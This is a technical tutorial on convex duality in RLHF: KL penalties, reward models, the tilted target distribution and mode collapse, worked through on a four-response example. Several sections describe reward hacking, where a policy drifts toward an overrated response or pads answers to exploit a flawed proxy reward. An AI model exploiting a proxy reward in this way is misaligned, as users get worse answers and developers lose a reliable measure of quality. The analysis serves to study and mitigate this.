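# Using convex duality to find what alignment training procedures optimize

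## Alignment training, penalties and convex conjugates

Alignment training shapes how a language model treats its users, after an earlier stage of training has taught it to predict text. Developers usually describe alignment training by a recipe (draw some responses, score them, adjust the weights) or by a loss function, the number that the adjustments reduce. Either description can leave unclear what the finished model will be good at, because a recipe may contain no explicit objective and a loss may contain a penalty whose effect on rare responses isn't obvious. Convex duality, a body of results from the mathematics of optimization, rewrites a maximization problem in other variables. The rewritten problem often shows the procedure's *hidden objective*, a criterion that the procedure's optimum or average update maximizes but that its description does not state.

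The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: training a model that can follow questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one component of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. We cover RLHF first because its mathematics carries over to much of the rest of post-training.

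### Language models as policies

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the continuation as the action.

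In the usual setup, the episode ends after the model's answer. Prompts come from a dataset, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so this is a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice and receives one payoff.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the recipe its best-known form, the InstructGPT models. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labelers. Labelers then ranked sampled outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The last step optimized the policy on another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. In the last step, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned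 model from the first step serves as the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training starts from this model and penalizes every departure from it.

### Reward models fitted to comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labelers to choose among responses instead. To turn choices into scores, one needs a model of how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that

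$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, using the sigmoid $\sigma$ assumes Gumbel-distributed noise in people's judgments, and other noise distributions lead to other losses.

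The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The zero point of a reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations average zero.

The data are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently, that rate would mean each labeler picks the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6. But labelers may also disagree because their preferences differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sometimes gives each annotator a separate hidden reward function, in which case a single reward function fitted to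 the pooled choices may not match any annotator's.

For both reasons, the learned score is a *proxy reward*, distinct from the true quality it stands for. Zhao gives the example of length. Annotators prefer detailed answers because the short ones omitted something important, the reward model learns to use length as a predictor, and optimization then produces padding.

### Four responses

A small example makes the later derivations checkable by hand. Take one prompt with four possible responses.

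| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0 |

Answer A is common and useless, while B and C are good. D is rare and bad, but the reward model overrates it, perhaps because labelers hardly ever saw anything like it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a labeler would choose D over B is 95% with the proxy rewards and 27% with the true rewards. The reference model's average reward is 0.53 under the proxy and 0.49 under the true rewards.

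### The KL penalty

Maximizing the average proxy reward alone would put all probability on D, which has a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scoring response, or on those tied for the top score, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

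RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the objective as an average over the distribution $\rho$ of prompts. With the penalty strength written as $\beta$, it is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

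The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers D has divergence $\log(1/0.01)\approx 4.61$. One that drops A and D, and keeps B and C in their old proportions, has $\log(1/0.49)\approx 0.71$. The penalty strength decides how these compare:

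| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | KL | $J$ at β = 1 | $J$ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Only B and C | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Always D | 4 | 0 | 4.61 | −0.61 | 1.70 |

Halving β moves the lowest-ranked policy to first place. None of the three policies is optimal at either setting; the next section finds the optimum. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both doubles $J$ without changing the ranking. β also doesn't determine a training run's final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

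The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. It is called the "reverse" KL when the policy comes first, as above, and the "forward" KL when the reference model does. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that minimizing the reverse KL concentrates the policy where the reference model has high probability, while minimizing the forward KL makes it cover everything the reference model can produce. The policy that drops A has a reverse KL of 0.71 and an infinite forward KL, because the reference model gives A half its probability and the policy gives it none. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, instead call the policy-first version "forward". They also write the coefficient as $1/\beta$, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

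Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy varied, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it was part of the task itself, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to maintain coherence. *CARE-RFT* (2026) notes that the penalty also blocks unfamiliar but useful reasoning, because the reverse KL penalty on a token grows without bound as the reference probability falls to zero. In its experiments, training without the penalty improved scores more on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, while training with it preserved calibration and factual accuracy.

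### Convex functions and their conjugates

The KL penalty has a property that makes all this tractable: it is convex in the policy's probabilities. A function $f$ is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values,

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')\le \lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x'),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The graph of a convex function is a bowl without dents, so every tangent line lies on or below the curve. At each position $x$, the highest of these lines touches the curve. The curve is therefore the upper envelope of its tangents, and anyone who has the full list of lines can redraw it.

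The *convex conjugate* is that list. For each slope $s$ it records how far below the origin the tangent with that slope crosses the vertical axis:

$$f^*(s)=\max_x\,[\,sx-f(x)\,].$$

Take $f(x)=x^2/2$. The bracket $sx-x^2/2$ peaks at $x=s$, so $f^*(s)=s^2/2$, and the tangent of slope $s$ is the line $sx-s^2/2$. At $x=3$ the tangent of slope 2 has height 4, the tangent of slope 4 also has height 4, and the tangent of slope 3 has height 4.5, which is $f(3)$. In general

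$$f(x)=\max_s\,[\,sx-f^*(s)\,],$$

so conjugating twice returns the original function. (This needs convexity, plus a mild continuity condition. A curve with a dent comes back with the dent bridged over, because no tangent from below reaches into it.) The formula for $f$ as a maximum over slopes is a *dual form*: the same quantity, stated in other variables. An economist would read $x$ as an amount produced, $f(x)$ as its cost and $s$ as the price, which makes $f^*(s)$ the best attainable profit.

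For a policy, the probabilities take the place of $x$, the rewards take the place of the slope, and the multiplication becomes an average. With a convex penalty $\Omega$ on a single prompt,

$$\Omega^*(r)=\max_\pi\Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\Omega(\pi)\Big].$$

If $\Omega$ is β times the KL divergence, the conjugate of the penalty, evaluated at the proxy rewards, is the best value the RLHF objective can reach on that prompt. Its derivative with respect to each response's reward is the probability of that response under the best policy, just as the slope $s$ led back to the point $x=s$ in the example. The double conjugate expresses the penalty as a maximum over reward vectors. Brekelmans and colleagues use this to recast the penalty as an imagined adversary who tampers with the rewards.

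The KL divergence is convex in the probabilities but generally not in the weights of the network that produces them. So the duality throughout this section describes a policy that can be any distribution, and a real network can only approximate such a policy.

### Three strengths of "is really optimizing"

Because of that gap, it matters exactly what a claim of hidden optimization asserts. The strongest claim is that two objectives have equal value for every policy. Korbak and colleagues give a simple example. If the reward includes the penalty, so that a response earns $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, then the average of this modified reward under $\pi$ equals $J(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. Such an identity holds for half-trained models and small networks as well as for ideal ones. They also write $J$ as proportional to minus the KL divergence from the policy to an ideal target distribution.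 Strictly, $J$ equals a constant minus β times that divergence, but omitting the constant changes only the values, not the ranking of policies.

Two objectives that share only their optimum can rank other policies very differently. Korbak and colleagues mention Generative Distributional Control, a fine-tuning method that minimizes the forward KL to a target, whereas RLHF minimizes the reverse KL. If both methods have the same target and the policy can match it exactly, they have the same optimum. But in the four-response example at β = 1, the RLHF objective is 0.29 for the policy "only B and C" and about −0.4 for a policy that answers D 97% of the time and each other response 1%. The forward KL reverses this order because it is infinite for the first policy, which never answers A, and finite for the second. A shared optimum therefore supports conclusions about where unlimited training would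 end, but few about a model that stopped training early or could not represent the target.

Some recipes have no objective to compare, only an update rule, and for them the claim concerns the average gradient. Suppose a procedure draws a response $y$ from the policy and changes the weights along $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Averaged over draws, this is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y),$$

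the gradient of expected reward, although the expression $r(y)\log\pi(y)$ that the program differentiates is not expected reward and may have a quite different value. The match covers the direction of the average step and leaves out the noise in single steps. It is also easy to break. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, clips large updates, and its average step can then depart from the gradient of $J$. Some update rules are not on average the gradient of any function, and for those the question of what they maximize has no exact answer.

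### Attitudes to risk, and toward what

Criteria differ in how they treat gambles. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* under a criterion is the sure reward that the criterion ranks equal to the gamble. If a gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, its certainty equivalent is 0.5, the average, under a *risk-neutral* criterion, lower under a *risk-averse* one, and higher under a *risk-seeking* one. Alignment training involves at least four sources of chance, and a procedure can be averse to one and seeking toward another, so calling it "risk-averse" is not very informative without naming the source.

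The policy is a distribution, so the response the model draws is random. The reference model, for example, answers D once in a hundred tries. The quality of the drawn response is also uncertain because the reward model may be wrong, and drawing more responses does not average that error away. Ouyang and colleagues measured one part of this second uncertainty by dividing labelers into five groups and fitting reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This drop in accuracy is small, but it was measured on ordinary responses, not ones like D.

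The environment may also react unpredictably, such as when a tool fails or a user changes course. The bandit setup excludes this unpredictability, but it is present when the model acts over many steps.

The last source of uncertainty is which prompt will arrive. $J$ is risk-neutral toward prompts because it averages over them. At equal penalty, a policy that gets a reward of 0.5 on every prompt scores the same as one that gets 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

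## Deriving the dual of a training objective step by step

A short calculation finds the best policy for the four-response prompt, which differs from the reference model, "only B and C", and "always D". The same calculation works for any well-behaved convex penalty.

### The procedure

The procedure uses the fact from the previous section that the gradient of the conjugate Ω\* is the best policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) states this for a finite list of actions and a penalty Ω that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. A small change in the rewards then changes the best policy by at most a proportionate amount. Without a penalty, the best policy can jump from one response to another as soon as the second has the higher reward.

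This gives a derivation in five steps:

1. Write the objective for one prompt as a function of a distribution $q$ over responses, leaving out the network's weights.
2. Split it into an average of fixed rewards, which is linear in $q$, and a convex penalty $\Omega(q)$.
3. Compute the conjugate $\Omega^*(r)$, the largest attainable value of average reward minus penalty.
4. Differentiate $\Omega^*$ with respect to each response's reward. The derivatives are the probabilities of the best policy.
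5. Compare the objective with its dual form at policies other than the best one, and state which equivalence holds: equal values everywhere, a shared optimum, or a matching average update.

It is tempting to stop after finding the optimum. The cost function $f(x)=x^2/2$ from the previous section shows what the final comparison adds. At a price of 3 the profit is $3x-x^2/2$, and completing the square gives

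$$3x-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2=4.5-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-3)^2.$$

The best profit is 4.5, at $x=3$, and the last term is the exact loss from producing any other amount. A similar formula holds for a differentiable convex penalty Ω on policies, provided the best policy gives every response positive probability. The loss from choosing another policy $q$ is then the height of Ω at $q$ above its tangent plane at the best policy, called a Bregman divergence.

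### The soft value and the tilted distribution

For RLHF the penalty is $\Omega(q)=\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the derivative with respect to $q(y)$ must be the same for every response. That derivative is $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta$. Hence, for some constant $c$,

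$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=c\quad\text{for every }y,$$

which gives $q(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-c)/\beta}$. Making the probabilities add up to 1 fixes the constant at $c=\beta\log Z$, and the best policy is

$$p^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the *target distribution*, which maximizes the objective when the policy can be any distribution. Statisticians call it an exponential tilt of the reference model because we get it by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and then rescaling. Since the objective is concave in $q$, a point where the derivatives are equal is a global maximum.

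The constant $c$ is also the reward of each response after its share of the penalty. Averaging it under $p^*$ therefore gives the objective's largest value, which is the conjugate:

$$\Omega^*(r)=\max_q J(q)=\beta\log Z=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

This number, the *soft value*, lies between the reference model's average reward, which a developer gets without further training, and the highest reward of any response. Its derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which is $p^*(y)$ again, as the procedure requires.

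The logarithm comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) gives the log-average-exponential as the conjugate of the KL divergence over normalized distributions. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the divergence to functions that need not add up to 1, and their conjugate, $\beta(Z-1)$ in this notation, has no logarithm. Two papers can therefore give different but correct conjugates for "the KL penalty".

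Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt adds the same constant to the soft value and leaves $p^*$ unchanged. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt, soft values can't be compared between prompts.

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case of the formula to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. The general case is usually named after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, who published it in 1976, and physicists call it the Gibbs variational principle. Control theorists, reinforcement learning researchers and people fine-tuning language models each arrived at it later, largely independently.

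### The four responses solved

At β = 1 the calculation needs only one exponential per response:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward $r$ | $e^{r}$ | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.343 |
| C | 0.19 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.516 | 0.217 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.230 |

The products add up to $Z=2.378$, whose logarithm is 0.866. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the last column. We can check the result because the penalized reward should be the same for every response. For A it is $0-\log(0.210/0.50)\approx 0.87$, and for D it is $4-\log(0.230/0.01)\approx 0.87$.

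We can also test the gradient rule by raising D's proxy reward from 4 to 4.1, which lifts the soft value from 0.866 to 0.890. The rise per unit of reward is 0.24, which lies between D's probability before the change (0.230) and after it (0.248).

Repeating the calculation at other penalty strengths gives:

| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 1.382 | 2.378 | 33.930 |
| Soft value | 0.647 | 0.866 | 1.762 |
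| Probability of A | 36.2% | 21.0% | 1.5% |
| Probability of B | 35.8% | 34.3% | 6.5% |
| Probability of C | 22.7% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| Probability of D | 5.3% | 23.0% | 87.9% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.799 | 1.479 | 3.621 |
| Average true reward | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.107 |
| KL from the reference model | 0.076 | 0.612 | 3.718 |

In each column, the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence equals the soft value. B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their reference ratio of 30 to 19 throughout.

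D comes to dominate abruptly as β falls because β sits inside an exponent. The target multiplies the reference odds of D against B, which are 1 to 30, by $e^{3/\beta}$. Halving β squares that factor, so going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises it from 20 to 403. As β falls, the true reward rises from 0.49 in the reference model to a peak of about 0.60 near β = 1.4 and then falls sharply, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

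### An identity for every policy

So far the derivation has produced the best value and the best policy. To compare the objective with its dual form elsewhere, put the formula for $p^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)\,Z}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\,r(y).$$

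Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

This is the KL version of completing the square. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that it makes the calculus unnecessary. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between equal distributions, so the identity alone proves that $\beta\log Z$ is the maximum and that only $p^*$ attains it. Setting derivatives equal is then only a way to guess $p^*$.

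*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reads the last term as regret: a candidate policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from the target. For the three policies of the previous section, this gives:

| Policy | $J$ at β = 1 | KL to target | $J$ at β = 0.5 | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 2.46 |
| Only B and C | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 2.24 |
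| Always D | −0.61 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 0.13 |

The formula for $p^*$ alone does not give these rankings, which matter most when the network cannot represent $p^*$. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity holds within any restricted class of policies. Since $\beta\log Z$ is the same for all of them, the policy with the highest $J$ in the class has the smallest reverse KL to the target.

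Suppose a network cannot distinguish B from D, so every policy it can represent gives B thirty times the probability of D. B and D then behave like one response with a reference probability of 0.31 and an average reward of 1.10, and the tilting formula applies to the merged list. At β = 0.5, the network's best policy answers D 1.9% of the time, whereas the target $p^*$ does so 88% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the formula for $p^*$ would wrongly expect mostly D. The network's policy has an objective of 0.77, compared with 1.76 for the target. Its true reward is higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.11, because the network's limitation happens to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's error.

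With many prompts, the shortfall is β times the average divergence over the prompt distribution. Because a network uses the same weights for all prompts, reducing the divergence on one prompt may require increasing it on another. In the identity, each change is multiplied by the prompt's probability.

The identity also holds before training reaches an optimum. The soft value doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient of $J$ is −β times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ at every point. Programs usually put the penalty inside the reward, which then depends on the weights, but a policy-gradient update ignores that dependence. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show why this doesn't change the expected gradient. On average, the omitted term is $-\beta\sum_y q(y)\nabla\log q(y)$, which equals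 $-\beta\,\nabla\sum_y q(y)$, and that is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

Their paper also covers Distributional Policy Gradients, where the same shortcut would mislead. This method fits a model to a chosen target by reducing the forward KL from the target to the policy. Its update looks like reward maximization with the reward $P(y)/q(y)$, where $P$ is the target before normalization and $q$ is the policy. But the average of that reward under $q$ is $\sum_y P(y)$, which is the same for every policy that gives all responses some probability, so the method cannot be maximizing it.

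For KL-penalized RLHF, then, the derivation establishes the strongest of the three equivalences: equal values at every policy. Other objectives may yield less. Consider the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which is concave in $q$ but not linear when $k>1$. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that with a KL penalty the optimum is still a tilted reference model, though the tilt now depends on the optimum's own success rate. In place of the identity they obtain

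$$J(q)-J(p^*)\le-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

The divergence now gives only a minimum loss. A policy closer to the optimum can rank below one farther away.

### Conditions, and what fails without them

**The reference model must give positive probability to every response under consideration.** If a policy uses a response that the reference model never gives, its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) keeps the identity in this case by letting both sides equal minus infinity, so all such policies have the same value, however good the new response is.

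The optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference model does. Matrenok and colleagues explain that moving a small probability ε onto an unused response improves the penalty term by roughly $\beta\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the reward changes only in proportion to ε. When ε is small enough, the improvement in the penalty term is always larger than any loss of reward.

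Standard language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of about 20.7β to offset its low probability.

**$Z$ must be finite.** It always is when the list of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise it can be infinite. Suppose the reference model writes a response of length $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and the reward equals the length. At β = 1, a policy that always writes $n$ tokens, and otherwise follows the reference model, gets a reward of $n$ and a penalty of $0.69n$. The objective grows without limit as $n$ does, so there is no best policy and no target. A cap on length makes $Z$ finite, but the target then concentrates near the cap. Without a cap, $Z$ is finite in this example only when β exceeds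 1.44.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) uses the same two conditions for continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models. With infinitely many outputs, the reward may not have a finite average under the tilted distribution, and then policies can come arbitrarily close to the soft value without any of them attaining it. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), an economics paper that uses the tilting formula to allocate opportunities, therefore also assumes that this average is finite.

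Even when $Z$ is finite, it can be hard to estimate from samples. At β = 0.5, D contributes 88% of $Z$ but makes up only 1% of the reference model's samples. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no D, in which case the estimated soft value is typically about 0.71 instead of the true 1.76.

**The optimum must be reachable** for the formula for $p^*$ to describe the trained model. The identity holds without this condition, but the best available policy may be very different from the target. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the first token equals the last. The policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it cannot use the first token, which the third has to match. At β = 0.1, the target is spread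 over all nine correct sequences, but gradient ascent on $J$ put 97% of the probability on a single sequence that repeats one token three times.

That concentrated policy scores well on $J$. The policy in the same class with the smallest forward KL from the nine-sequence distribution is more varied, but it is correct only about 39% of the time.

The training algorithm may fail to find the target even if the policy class contains it. When Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the policy could represent the target exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model with exact gradients still collapsed when β was small.

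## Finding the target distribution, and why it can lack diversity

Maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing the reverse KL divergence to the target $p^*$. Statisticians face the same kind of problem when they approximate a Bayesian posterior with a more manageable distribution. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is better understood as this kind of approximation.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

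The target distribution $p^*$ has the same form as a posterior from Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the products to add up to 1.

$e^4$ is too large to be a likelihood because it exceeds 1, but we can divide every likelihood by the largest one without changing the posterior. We can then picture a filter that accepts response $y$ with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$. In the four-response example at β = 1, the filter accepts every D, 5.0% of B's and C's, and 1.8% of A's. Out of 1,000 samples from the reference model, it accepts on average 9.2 of the 500 A's, 14.9 of the 300 B's, 9.5 of the 190 C's and all 10 D's. Among the accepted responses, 21.0% are A, 34.3%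 are B, 21.7% are C and 23.0% are D, which is the target distribution.

This procedure, called rejection sampling, needs no training but discards about 96% of the samples. RLHF corresponds to *variational inference*, which searches a family of distributions for the member with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. It does so by maximizing the evidence lower bound, which is the average log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. For the filter above, that bound is $J(q)/\beta-r_{\max}/\beta$, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing $J$.

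The mathematics above is exact, but calling the reward "evidence" is an interpretation. Korbak and colleagues take the evidence to be that the policy is optimal for the reward, which is assumed rather than observed. The exponential form of the likelihood is also a convention. For a hard rule, such as a ban on cursing, they suggest a likelihood of 1 for permitted text and 0 for all other text.

Halving the penalty strength β squares every likelihood, as a second, independent acceptance by the same filter would. Lowering β therefore acts like adding observations, but the developer chooses β, and no actual data correspond to it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't yet explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the average reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model.

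The Bayesian reading is still useful because it separates two kinds of failure. A developer may specify the wrong target, or training may approximate the right one badly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) accordingly treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which also allows other targets and other ways of approximating them.

Korbak and colleagues also credit the KL penalty with preserving the diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the optimum cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution, since no response loses all its probability. This is correct, but it guarantees little diversity. At β = 0.1, the target in the four-response example gives B a probability of about three in a trillion, and a user would only ever see D.

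### Reading the target's shape

To see how concentrated a target is, compare two responses. The constant $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw three consequences from this formula.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the target distribution grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A reward model's scores can easily differ by 0.1 for reasons that no user would care about.

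If two responses have equal rewards, as B and C do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference distribution at every β. The same holds for groups of responses, such as those using two different methods to solve a problem, if both methods always earn full marks. Lowering β takes probability away from wrong answers, but it doesn't make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one.

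If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response is more probable. The two are equally probable when

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

For D and B this is $3/\log 30\approx 0.88$, and B is more probable than D only when β is above this value. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, where it predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132. The preferred region changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

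### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself often specifies collapse, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would produce a model with little variety. They call a target distribution "multimodal" if it gives all high-reward responses high probability. The objective's target is not multimodal in two common settings: when the penalty is weak and rewards differ slightly, and when rewards are equal but reference probabilities are very unequal.

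In the first failure, the objective creates a concentration that the reference model did not have, while in the second it only preserves the reference model's imbalance. Calling the second "collapse" makes sense only if good answers ought to be equally likely.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), aims at exactly that. The developer picks a threshold τ for a good response. Among the responses that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor $z$. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are, and every response at or above it gets

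$$\bar r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+r(z).$$

Substituting this into the target gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$ for every good response, so all of them have the same probability. In practice, the algorithm chooses the anchor within each batch of samples, which adds a couple of lines of code to training.

In the four-response example with τ = 1, the reward model counts B, C and D as good, and B is the anchor. The targets change as follows:

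| | β = 1, ordinary | β = 1, MARA | β = 0.5, ordinary | β = 0.5, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 21.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Probability of B | 34.3% | 27.7% | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| Probability of C | 21.7% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 31.0% |
| Probability of D | 23.0% | 27.7% | 87.9% | 31.0% |
| Average true reward | 0.560 | 0.554 | 0.107 | 0.620 |

At β = 0.5, the true reward improves greatly because MARA ignores differences in proxy reward above the threshold, and so ignores most of the error in D's score. But D still ends up as likely as B. Any rare response that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold gets the same boost, so if there are many of these, their total probability can exceed that of the good responses.

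GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one run ended with the model producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often, with similar rewards.

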